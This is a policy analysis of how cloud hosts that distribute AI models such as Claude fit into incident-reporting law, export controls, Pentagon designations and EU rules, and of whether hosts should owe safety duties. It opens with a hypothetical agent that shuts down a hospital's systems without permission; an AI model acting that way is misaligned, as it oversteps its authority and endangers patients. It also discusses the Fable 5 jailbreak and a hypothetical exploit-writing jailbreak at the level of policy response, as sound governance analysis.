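Suppose an agent running on Claude through Bedrock shuts down a hospital's systems without permission, and a patient dies. AWS learns of it and tells Anthropic, which can't see Bedrock traffic, ten days later. Anthropic then has 15 days to report to California, so the state might not receive a report until 25 days after AWS knew. In New York the delay would be 13 days, because Anthropic must report within 72 hours of having enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred.

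Neither law requires AWS to tell Anthropic anything. Only their contract could require it, and its terms aren't public. The reporting system therefore has a gap when a host sees an incident that the developer can't.

AWS itself could report the incident to the state. Both laws provide a form for members of the public, and neither excludes companies from using it. The form has fields for the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether the developer was using the model internally. Officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, so a host's warning could go unread.

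The states can still change these limits. California's technology department can advise the legislature on which companies the law should cover. New York's new office can consider further reporting requirements when it writes its rules.

### The European Union's two sets of rules

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for finished systems. Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The Act doesn't set a reporting deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

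The provider is the company that develops the model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. AWS sells Claude as Anthropic's model, so Anthropic is the provider. A host can become a provider by heavily modifying a model. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of a third of the computing used to train the original model. Microsoft's retraining of R1 almost certainly used far less.

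Article 24 applies to distributors only when they supply high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before supplying one, a distributor must check that it carries the EU's CE safety mark and comes with a declaration of conformity and instructions. A distributor that has reason to think the system breaks the rules can't supply it until someone fixes it. If a system already on sale turns out to be dangerous, the distributor must make sure someone corrects, withdraws or recalls it, and must immediately inform the provider or importer and the national authorities.

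A host that sells a finished recruitment tool in its online marketplace could therefore be a distributor. Article 24 doesn't cover selling access to Claude, because Claude is a model and the article applies to systems. If an employer builds its own recruitment tool on Claude, the duties for that tool fall mainly on the employer.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, the National Law Review reported. Article 24 is in the same part of the Act as the other high-risk duties, so the delay should apply to it too. The incident-reporting duty for general-purpose models is in a different chapter and already applies.

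### Informal reports

The remaining channel is informal contact, such as the phone call that brought Amazon's finding to the US government. It suits early warnings because a jailbreak that nobody has used yet falls below every legal threshold in the table. If a host waited until the jailbreak met one, people would already have been hurt.

But an informal report leaves little for anyone else to check. For example, Axios reported only that the other five companies had called officials about Fable 5, while Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said all six companies had tested the model and found a workaround. If Fox is right, the case against the safeguards was much stronger than Anthropic has suggested. Outsiders can't settle the question without a record of who reported what.

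Even California's short form would have helped, because it requires the reporter to give reasons in writing. If Amazon had put its reasons in writing and sent Anthropic a copy, all three sides could at least have argued about the same claims.

Governments also make informal requests. In June, officials asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW. Such a request needs no legal basis, and the company has no formal order to appeal. After the Fable 5 shutdown, OpenAI also knew that refusing could lead to a similar shutdown.

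### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity a week before Fable 5 came out. He had delayed it at the last minute because he worried that it would "get in the way" of American innovation, according to Gold's *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs*. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates two voluntary programmes that could matter to hosts.

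The first is for testing models before release. Officials had 60 days to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers may see the results "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is covered without learning exactly why. The Commerce Department already ran a voluntary testing programme. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) noted that the order gave no specifics on safety testing.

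This programme is for developers. Amazon could submit a model it had trained, but the order gives it no role in submitting Claude. A host could get early access as one of the trusted partners that the developer and the government choose together. If AWS had received Fable 5 a few weeks early this way, its researchers might have found the jailbreak before any customer could use the model.

Section 2(d) sets up the second programme, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The Treasury had 30 days to form it, with help from the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for flaws so that companies don't duplicate one another's work, confirm that the flaws are real, and help distribute patches. The order invites "the AI industry" and operators of critical infrastructure to join, an invitation broad enough to include Amazon, Microsoft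 and Google. It is unclear whether any of them has joined.

The Treasury's role makes it less surprising that Andy Jassy took Amazon's finding to the Treasury secretary. But he did so nine days after Trump signed the order, before either programme was due to exist. The clearinghouse would also have been poorly suited to handle the report. It could pass a flaw in open-source code to the code's maintainers, but the order does not task it with judging whether an AI model's safeguards are good enough.

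The order states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get approval before any foreigner could use Fable 5. This requirement doesn't legally conflict with the order, because the limit applies only to that section and doesn't affect export law. Anthropic couldn't have relied on the order in court either, since it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

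On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another voluntary agreement, a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to NDTV Profit. Google was the only one of the three large hosts to sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so it doesn't oblige even Google to report a problem with another company's model.

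### Export controls on a model

An export control requires a company to get a licence before it sends something abroad. According to the law firm Steptoe, the June order also applied to foreigners inside the United States under the "deemed export" rule. To keep the models available, Anthropic would have needed licences covering all its foreign users and staff.

*Anthropic Halts Foreign Accesss To Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (Ranasinghe, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic attributes the directive to "national security authorities", which could refer to several laws. The most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department decide which goods, software and technology need an export licence. Commerce can impose this requirement on one company by letter, without first publishing a rule, as it has done to restrict Nvidia's sales of chips to China.

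Unlike an exported chip, a model usually stays in the country when foreigners use it. The ordinary rule on deemed exports covers technology and source code that a company releases to a foreigner. Someone who asks Fable 5 to check a program receives an answer but not the model's parameters. Anthropic could therefore have argued that most of its customers received no controlled technology. Commerce could have replied that a model able to write attack code supplies controlled technology in its answers. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the June dispute didn't settle which argument is right.

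Steptoe quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calling the deemed-export controls "just absurd". But the concern behind them had bipartisan support. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said he agreed with the administration and found the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning".

The order's legal effect on hosts is also unclear. Lutnick addressed his letter to Anthropic, but AWS ran its own copy of Fable 5 and served it to foreign customers. If that service was an export, AWS might have been the exporter. It is unclear whether AWS received its own letter. This uncertainty made no practical difference because Anthropic withdrew the model everywhere.

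Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick noted that Anthropic would work with the government on protocols and standards for assessing models' security, as *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports. The executive order had made this kind of cooperation voluntary, but Anthropic agreed to it while the government was keeping its best product off the market.

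### The Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation

The Defense Department had used a different power against Anthropic a few months earlier, when it labelled the company a "supply chain risk" for refusing to change its models' guardrails for military use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved in March to remove Anthropic's models from military work, according to Insurance Journal, but other agencies, including the NSA, kept working with the company.

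The main law behind such designations (section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code) lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive purchases. It defines the risk as an adversary sabotaging or subverting a system, for example by hiding a back door in a router. A dispute over which uses of its product a supplier will allow doesn't fit that definition well. The Pentagon must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. It must also notify Congress, but it doesn't have to warn the supplier first.

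Hegseth first announced on social media that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have made Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all sell cloud services to the military, choose between hosting Claude and keeping their Pentagon contracts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said that the department's formal letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

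The three hosts adopted the narrower reading. Each said in March that it would keep offering Claude for work unrelated to the Defense Department. An insurer using Claude on Bedrock therefore saw no change, while a contractor building software for the Pentagon had to use another model.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's action in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law. Neither ruling was a final decision on whether the Pentagon had acted lawfully.

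### The EU's power to restrict a model

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. It can also ask the provider to mitigate a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about one. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments. A provider that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

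The Commission sends its request to the provider. If it asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, AWS would lose the model in Europe because Anthropic would have to stop supplying it there, much as happened in June. A customer in Ohio could keep using the model.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

| | Export control on Fable 5 | Supply-chain-risk designation | EU restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the developer | 90 minutes, according to sources close to Anthropic; officials describe a longer effort | The main law requires none in advance | Normally at least ten working days to respond, less if the matter is urgent |
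| Reasons | Given verbally; no specific details in the letter | A written finding, parts of which the Pentagon may withhold | Exact grounds in writing |
| Appeal | Within the Commerce Department; very limited in court | The main law limits court review, but Anthropic obtained a temporary block | EU courts |
| Effect on hosts | Fable 5 disappeared worldwide | Hosts had to keep Claude out of Pentagon work | The host would lose the model in the EU |

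Export control gives a developer the least protection of the three. The 2018 law exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the usual court review, so Anthropic would probably have had to argue that Lutnick had exceeded his powers or violated the Constitution. A company losing millions of dollars a day has good reason to negotiate instead, even if it expects to win in court.

Gold reports that Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law at George Washington University, accepted that national security requires discretion but objected to "the absence of any meaningful process". Trump's comments support her objection. Asked in June whether he saw Anthropic as a national security threat, he replied, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe", and a developer can't design safeguards to meet a standard that changes within a week.

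The EU's procedure looks fairest as written, but the Commission has had the power to enforce these rules only since August 2026. The procedure's wait of ten working days would also be far too long if criminals were already using a jailbreak to attack hospitals, so the Commission would have to use its exception for urgent cases. A developer's protection would then depend on what the Commission considers urgent.

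Hosts have even less protection than developers. The EU gives the model's provider, not its host, the right to hear the grounds and respond, and in June the US government negotiated with Anthropic. AWS may have thousands of customers who depend on a model, and may have information the developer lacks about who is misusing it, but neither procedure guarantees AWS a hearing before the model goes offline.

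## Should cloud hosts be responsible for the safety of the models they distribute?

Hosts already do some of what a legal duty would require. AWS looks for misuse on Bedrock, Microsoft red-teams some of the models it sells, and Amazon reported the Fable 5 jailbreak although no law required it to. But each host chooses how much to do and whom to tell about the results, and a duty would take away some of that choice. Whether it would make people safer depends on what the duty covers and on who decides when a host and a developer disagree.

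### Why hosts are an obvious choice

Governments often make companies enforce rules on their customers. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to board some, and banks look for signs of money laundering. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar role for "compute providers", the companies that supply the computing power developers use to train and run AI models.

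Much of their reasoning also applies to the sale of finished models. A regulator could supervise Amazon, Microsoft and Google with a fairly small staff, but would need a larger one to supervise their customers directly, since Amazon's Bedrock alone has more than 300,000 active customers. The hosts bill these customers, so they have a name and a payment record for each account. They can also cut off an account or stop offering a model within minutes.

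A host can also test models it didn't build, as Amazon did with Fable 5. A host that sells several developers' models can try the same attack on all of them, whereas a developer can't easily test its rivals' unreleased safeguards.

### From renting computers to distributing models

Heim and colleagues focused mainly on customers who rent thousands of chips and run their own software on them. They excluded services that offer ready-made models, though they thought the same powers might help a government that wanted to regulate those services. On Bedrock, AWS chooses the models and runs them, so the four roles Heim and colleagues proposed work differently there.

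| Role | Host rents out computers | Host distributes a model |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects the customer's model from theft | Protects its own copy of the developer's model |
| Record keeper | Records which chips a customer used and for how long | Also records which models an account called |
| Verifier | Checks who the customer is and whether it is training a very large model | Checks whether the customer is misusing the model, which may mean reading prompts |
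| Enforcer | Can cut off an account, but can't easily single out one model | Can cut off an account or withdraw one model from everyone |

The duty to secure models carries over to hosts almost unchanged. A thief who copied Claude's parameters from AWS would have the model without its classifiers. Heim and colleagues judged that ordinary cloud security could stop opportunistic thieves but not well-funded state hackers, so a law might have to require more security than hosts provide by default.

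Enforcement is easier when the host distributes the model, because the host already knows where it is running. In 2024, a company that only rented out computers couldn't shut down a particular model without looking at its customer's code or data.

Hosts find it much harder to check what customers do with a model than to detect a large training run. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in a 2023 US executive order, would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days. A run that size is hard to hide, and a host can spot it from billing records and network traffic. Heim and colleagues cite experiments in which software used hardware measurements to distinguish between types of AI work with 95% accuracy. But a criminal who wants attack code from a hosted model may need only 20 short requests, which use about as much electricity as 20 harmless ones.

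The host therefore has to examine the text. Heim and colleagues considered it unacceptable for a provider to access customers' code and data directly, and their plan is attractive largely because it requires little confidential information. A duty to test models would keep that advantage, because the host's testers write their own prompts, but a duty to monitor customers' prompts would lose it.

### What should a host answer for?

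In 2022, a YouTuber trained a language model on posts from a notorious section of the forum 4chan. He had it post more than 30,000 messages there and shared the model on Hugging Face, where anyone could download it. Hugging Face had no policy for cases like this. Its chief executive first suggested keeping the model online with more warnings, but the company eventually blocked access. One user objected that "a model is a tool".

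In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) use this case to show how hard it is for a platform to judge a model. The platform could consider what the developer intended, what misuse it knows has happened, or what misuse is possible. They compare these approaches to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability (responsibility for harm regardless of fault).

AWS's responsibility would depend heavily on the standard chosen. Nobody designed Fable 5 for crime, so a test of intent would almost never make AWS responsible for it. Under strict liability, AWS might have to pay for every break-in carried out with Claude, however carefully it had tested the model. It would probably respond by dropping the most capable models or blocking a lot of legitimate security work. A knowledge standard would make AWS responsible if it learned of a serious jailbreak and did nothing.

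The knowledge standard is the fairest of these, but it gives hosts a reason not to test models. If AWS never tested Fable 5, it would never learn of a jailbreak it had to act on. A law could correct this by requiring hosts to do a minimum amount of testing on the most capable models. Microsoft, for example, would have had to evaluate Claude before offering it in Foundry. As of April 2026, it had not evaluated Claude.

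Such a requirement is more realistic for a cloud host than for the sites that Gorwa and Veale studied, where users upload the models. Hugging Face had more than 300,000 collections of model files in August 2023 and couldn't have had people test them all. Bedrock offers just over 100 models, and AWS chooses which ones to add.

### Can a host judge a rival's model?

Hosts own shares in some developers and compete with them, so they have reasons both to hide faults in those developers' models and to exaggerate them. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the cloud analyst David Linthicum, who said after the June shutdown that Amazon "will view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases". Another analyst, Dion Hinchcliffe, argued that Amazon was losing the race to build the best models and had little to lose if the leader suffered a setback. The Miami Herald's *Amazon CEO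 just made things uncomfortable for Anthropic* (2026) suggested that the case could give cloud companies new leverage over developers.

Heim and colleagues warned that a cloud company with close financial ties to a developer might collude with it on false reports, and gave Amazon and Anthropic as an example of such ties. They suggested outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and rules to keep cloud companies and developers independent of each other.

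Even a defensible decision looks self-interested when the company making it has a stake in the outcome. In 2021, GitHub, a software-sharing site that Microsoft owns, removed code that exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software. Hacking groups were already using those flaws, so GitHub had a reason to act. But security researchers routinely publish such code once a patch exists, and some of them suspected that GitHub was protecting its owner. After consulting its users, GitHub adopted a narrower rule against using its servers for attacks.

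These conflicts are a good reason not to let a host have the final say on a rival's model, but a weaker reason to ignore its findings. If AWS has to submit its prompts, the outputs and the number of attempts, other people can repeat the test whatever they think of Amazon's motives.

### What would customers lose?

A hospital that uses Claude to summarise patients' records might accept a host that tests Claude, but not one whose staff can read the summaries. Lawmakers could limit this problem by requiring all large hosts to test models but requiring monitoring only for the most dangerous models.

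Technology might eventually reduce the loss of privacy further. Heim and colleagues describe trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that can prove which software ran on data without revealing the data. In principle, a hospital could run an agreed classifier in such an area and send the host only the number of flags. But nobody had fully proved these methods in commercial use by 2024. Someone would still have to read a few of the flagged prompts, though that person could work for the hospital.

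### Will hosts overreact?

A company that fears punishment for missing a danger may report or remove far too much. Amazon's million unusable reports of child sexual abuse material are an example of excessive reporting, and GitHub's removal of youtube-dl, a tool for downloading videos, was an early example of excessive removal. GitHub removed the tool in 2020 at the US recording industry's request, then restored it after a public outcry and legal advice that the tool probably didn't break the law in question. GitHub also set up a $1 million fund to help developers fight such requests.

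The size of this problem depends on what hosts have to report. A duty to report every classifier flag would overwhelm a regulator with false alarms. If hosts had to report only severe jailbreaks that they had reproduced, the regulator might receive a few reports a month and could read them all.

A vague duty also helps people who want to suppress lawful speech. In 2023 Hugging Face removed models that could imitate China's leader, Xi Jinping, singing. It cited a licence that prohibited political use and later said the request came from a rights holder. Gorwa and Veale couldn't establish whether officials were behind the request. A law that told hosts to remove "harmful" models would invite similar requests, so it should name the harms it covers, such as expert help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

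### Would misuse simply move elsewhere?

Some users leave as soon as a platform tightens its rules. When Civitai, a site for image-generating models, tightened its rules in 2023, one user reported spending an hour downloading models of celebrities in case they disappeared. The downloaded copies kept working whatever Civitai did next. An attacker could likewise leave Bedrock for an open-weight model or a host in a country with looser rules.

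The objection that attackers would switch to another model or host is strongest when the alternatives are as capable. If an open-weight model can write the same attack code as Claude, stricter rules for Bedrock inconvenience honest customers and barely slow attackers. Otherwise, attackers have to use a weaker model, which is much of what the rules are meant to achieve. Anthropic could also refuse to supply a host that ignored the rules, since closed models are available only from hosts the developer has chosen.

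Exempting small companies would also leave gaps. The main duties in the EU's law on online platforms apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub is important to software development but claimed only 11 to 12 million in 2023, according to Gorwa and Veale. For AI models, a threshold based on the model's abilities would be better than one based on the host's size.

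### Would duties give three companies too much power?

Compliance costs money, and a small host can't afford as many testers as Amazon. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that regulation could concentrate power in the largest cloud companies, though they expected the effect to be limited because only a few providers can support frontier AI. Smaller hosts could share one set of test results instead of each paying for its own.

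A more serious concern is that developers depend on hosts for customers. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through them. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google all had to judge whether a model was safe, a new developer that failed to convince them could lose access to most business customers.

But the three companies already have much of this power. AWS can stop offering a model, and no public rule requires it to explain why. A safety duty could make that power easier to challenge if it came with published standards, written reasons and a right to appeal. Otherwise, it would give the hosts an official excuse for decisions made for commercial reasons.

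### Identity checks on cloud customers

US officials have spent more effort on identifying cloud customers than on deciding what hosts should do about unsafe models. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities. By September 2023, the Biden White House was considering whether to force the large hosts to disclose information about their biggest customers, according to a Semafor report relayed by The Information.

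President Biden's October 2023 executive order extended the planned checks to foreign resellers of American cloud services, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) explains. It also called for reports on foreigners who train large AI models. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule in January to carry out both orders. The National Law Review describes the rule's three main parts: identity checks, a power to restrict certain foreigners' access, and reports on foreign training of models that could help with cyberattacks.

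The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. By then Trump had revoked the Biden order that called for the reports on AI training, but the identity checks also rested on an order Trump issued in 2021. It is unclear whether Commerce still plans to finish the rule.

Commerce then moved away from broad controls on cloud computing, announcing in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export regulation. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that after the rescission, no US export control would restrict renting cloud computing. But according to Kharon, which sells compliance data, Commerce also warned that cloud services for Chinese companies' AI models might need a licence if the provider knew the work was for military intelligence or weapons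 of mass destruction. Hosts therefore still have some reason to find out who their customers are, but they may also have a reason not to ask, because the rule depends on what they know.

The proposed rule might not have covered Bedrock directly. The law firm Akin notes in *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* that the rule applied to services on which customers can run software "that is not predefined". Someone who only sends prompts to Claude is using software that AWS has already set up. But customers can usually rent ordinary servers with the same AWS account, so AWS would probably have had to check its foreign Bedrock customers anyway.

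Checking identities would help in some cases. If a fraud ring opened five accounts under different company names, AWS might discover that one person owned all five companies. It could then combine the flags from those accounts and keep the owner from opening a sixth. Identity records would also give police a name to start with after an attack.

The checks wouldn't reveal what a customer was doing with the model. They would have missed the thieves in the Storm-2139 case, who used stolen keys to accounts in their victims' names. They also wouldn't identify the people who use a Bedrock customer's chatbot. The proposed rule covered only foreign customers, so an American fraudster could have avoided the checks without using a false name.

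Heim and colleagues wanted to extend identity checks to American customers, but only to those using enough computing power to build frontier models. That limit protects the privacy of ordinary users, but it also exempts almost everyone who might misuse a hosted model from the checks. Heim and colleagues warned that customers can fake much of the information hosts collect, and that some websites already claimed to use AI to make convincing pictures of identity documents.

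### Four ways to handle a dangerous finding

A duty to test models raises the question of who should decide what to do when a test finds a serious problem. The speeds in this table are rough estimates.

| Design | Who decides | How fast | What abuse it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | The developer | Hours, if it agrees that the fault is serious | It underrates the fault to keep selling the model |
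| Host must notify the developer first | The developer until a deadline; after that, the host can take the dispute to an outside authority | Hours to a few days | The host exaggerates a rival's faults, or the developer stalls until the deadline |
| Independent technical body | Experts who don't work for the host or the developer | A few days, if it has permanent staff | Companies use funding or access to their models to influence it |
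| Government agency with a statutory process | Officials who follow published rules and give written reasons | Hours for a temporary order, weeks for a lasting one | Officials punish a company they dislike |

The June order came from a government department but doesn't fit the last row of the table, because Anthropic received no specific written reasons and had little chance of a court appeal. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, told Roytburg that there was "nothing open and public" about how officials were making these decisions. He said the normal response to a jailbreak is to tell the company and let it patch the fault. This works well when the company agrees that the fault exists.

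### One severe jailbreak under each design

Suppose that at 6pm on a Friday, an AWS tester finds a short prompt that makes a new Claude model write code to exploit an unknown flaw in software that many hospitals use for patient records. The prompt works nine times out of ten, and no weaker model that AWS tries can produce the same code. As far as AWS knows, nobody else has found the prompt. The model is also available on Google Cloud, Foundry and Anthropic's own platform.

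If the developer alone is responsible, AWS sends the prompt to Anthropic. If Anthropic's engineers agree that it is dangerous, they might switch all coding requests to an older model by 9pm while they train a new classifier. No other arrangement is likely to be faster. But if they think the jailbreak is minor, the model stays online all weekend. AWS could withdraw the model from Bedrock, but an attacker could still use it in three other places.

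The host notifies the developer first. AWS has to send Anthropic its evidence on Friday evening, and Anthropic has 24 hours to reply in writing. If Anthropic dismisses the finding, AWS can take the dispute to an outside authority on Saturday evening, with Anthropic's reply attached. In the meantime, AWS can block the prompt on Bedrock and search any stored traffic for earlier uses. The rule needs an exception for attacks in progress, because waiting would be reckless if AWS found that someone had already used the prompt to attack a hospital. A host could abuse that exception by calling a harmless experiment an attack, but it would have to produce the logs later.

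In June, this rule would have left a record of when Anthropic received the report and how it replied. But the rule does little about a host that keeps quiet to protect its investment, unless an employee reports the host or someone else finds the same jailbreak.

Experts at an independent technical body receive the prompt on Friday night and try it on Claude and several rival models. By Sunday evening they can confirm that only the new Claude model produces the code. That resolves the question that divided Anthropic and the government in June, and neither side has to trust the other's tests. However, the hospitals may remain exposed for two days, and more people now know the prompt. The body also needs a contract or a law to back its rating, which can't take a model offline by itself.

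**A government agency with a statutory process** could order all four services to restrict the model by Saturday morning. It would have to state the danger in writing and say which tests the model must pass. Heim and colleagues thought that powers to halt a model should come with "a process for appeal and corrective action". Making the order expire automatically, perhaps after 72 hours, might protect Anthropic more than an appeal would, because few courts could hear the case in that time. Only this one of the four designs can reliably stop a developer that refuses to act, but it would also do the most damage if an order were mistaken or vindictive.

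These designs would work better in sequence than as alternatives. AWS could notify Anthropic immediately, the technical body could test the finding if the companies disagreed, and the agency could step in if a severe jailbreak remained unfixed. The sequence would still need a rule to protect the hospitals in the hours before testing is finished, such as sending all coding requests to an older model.
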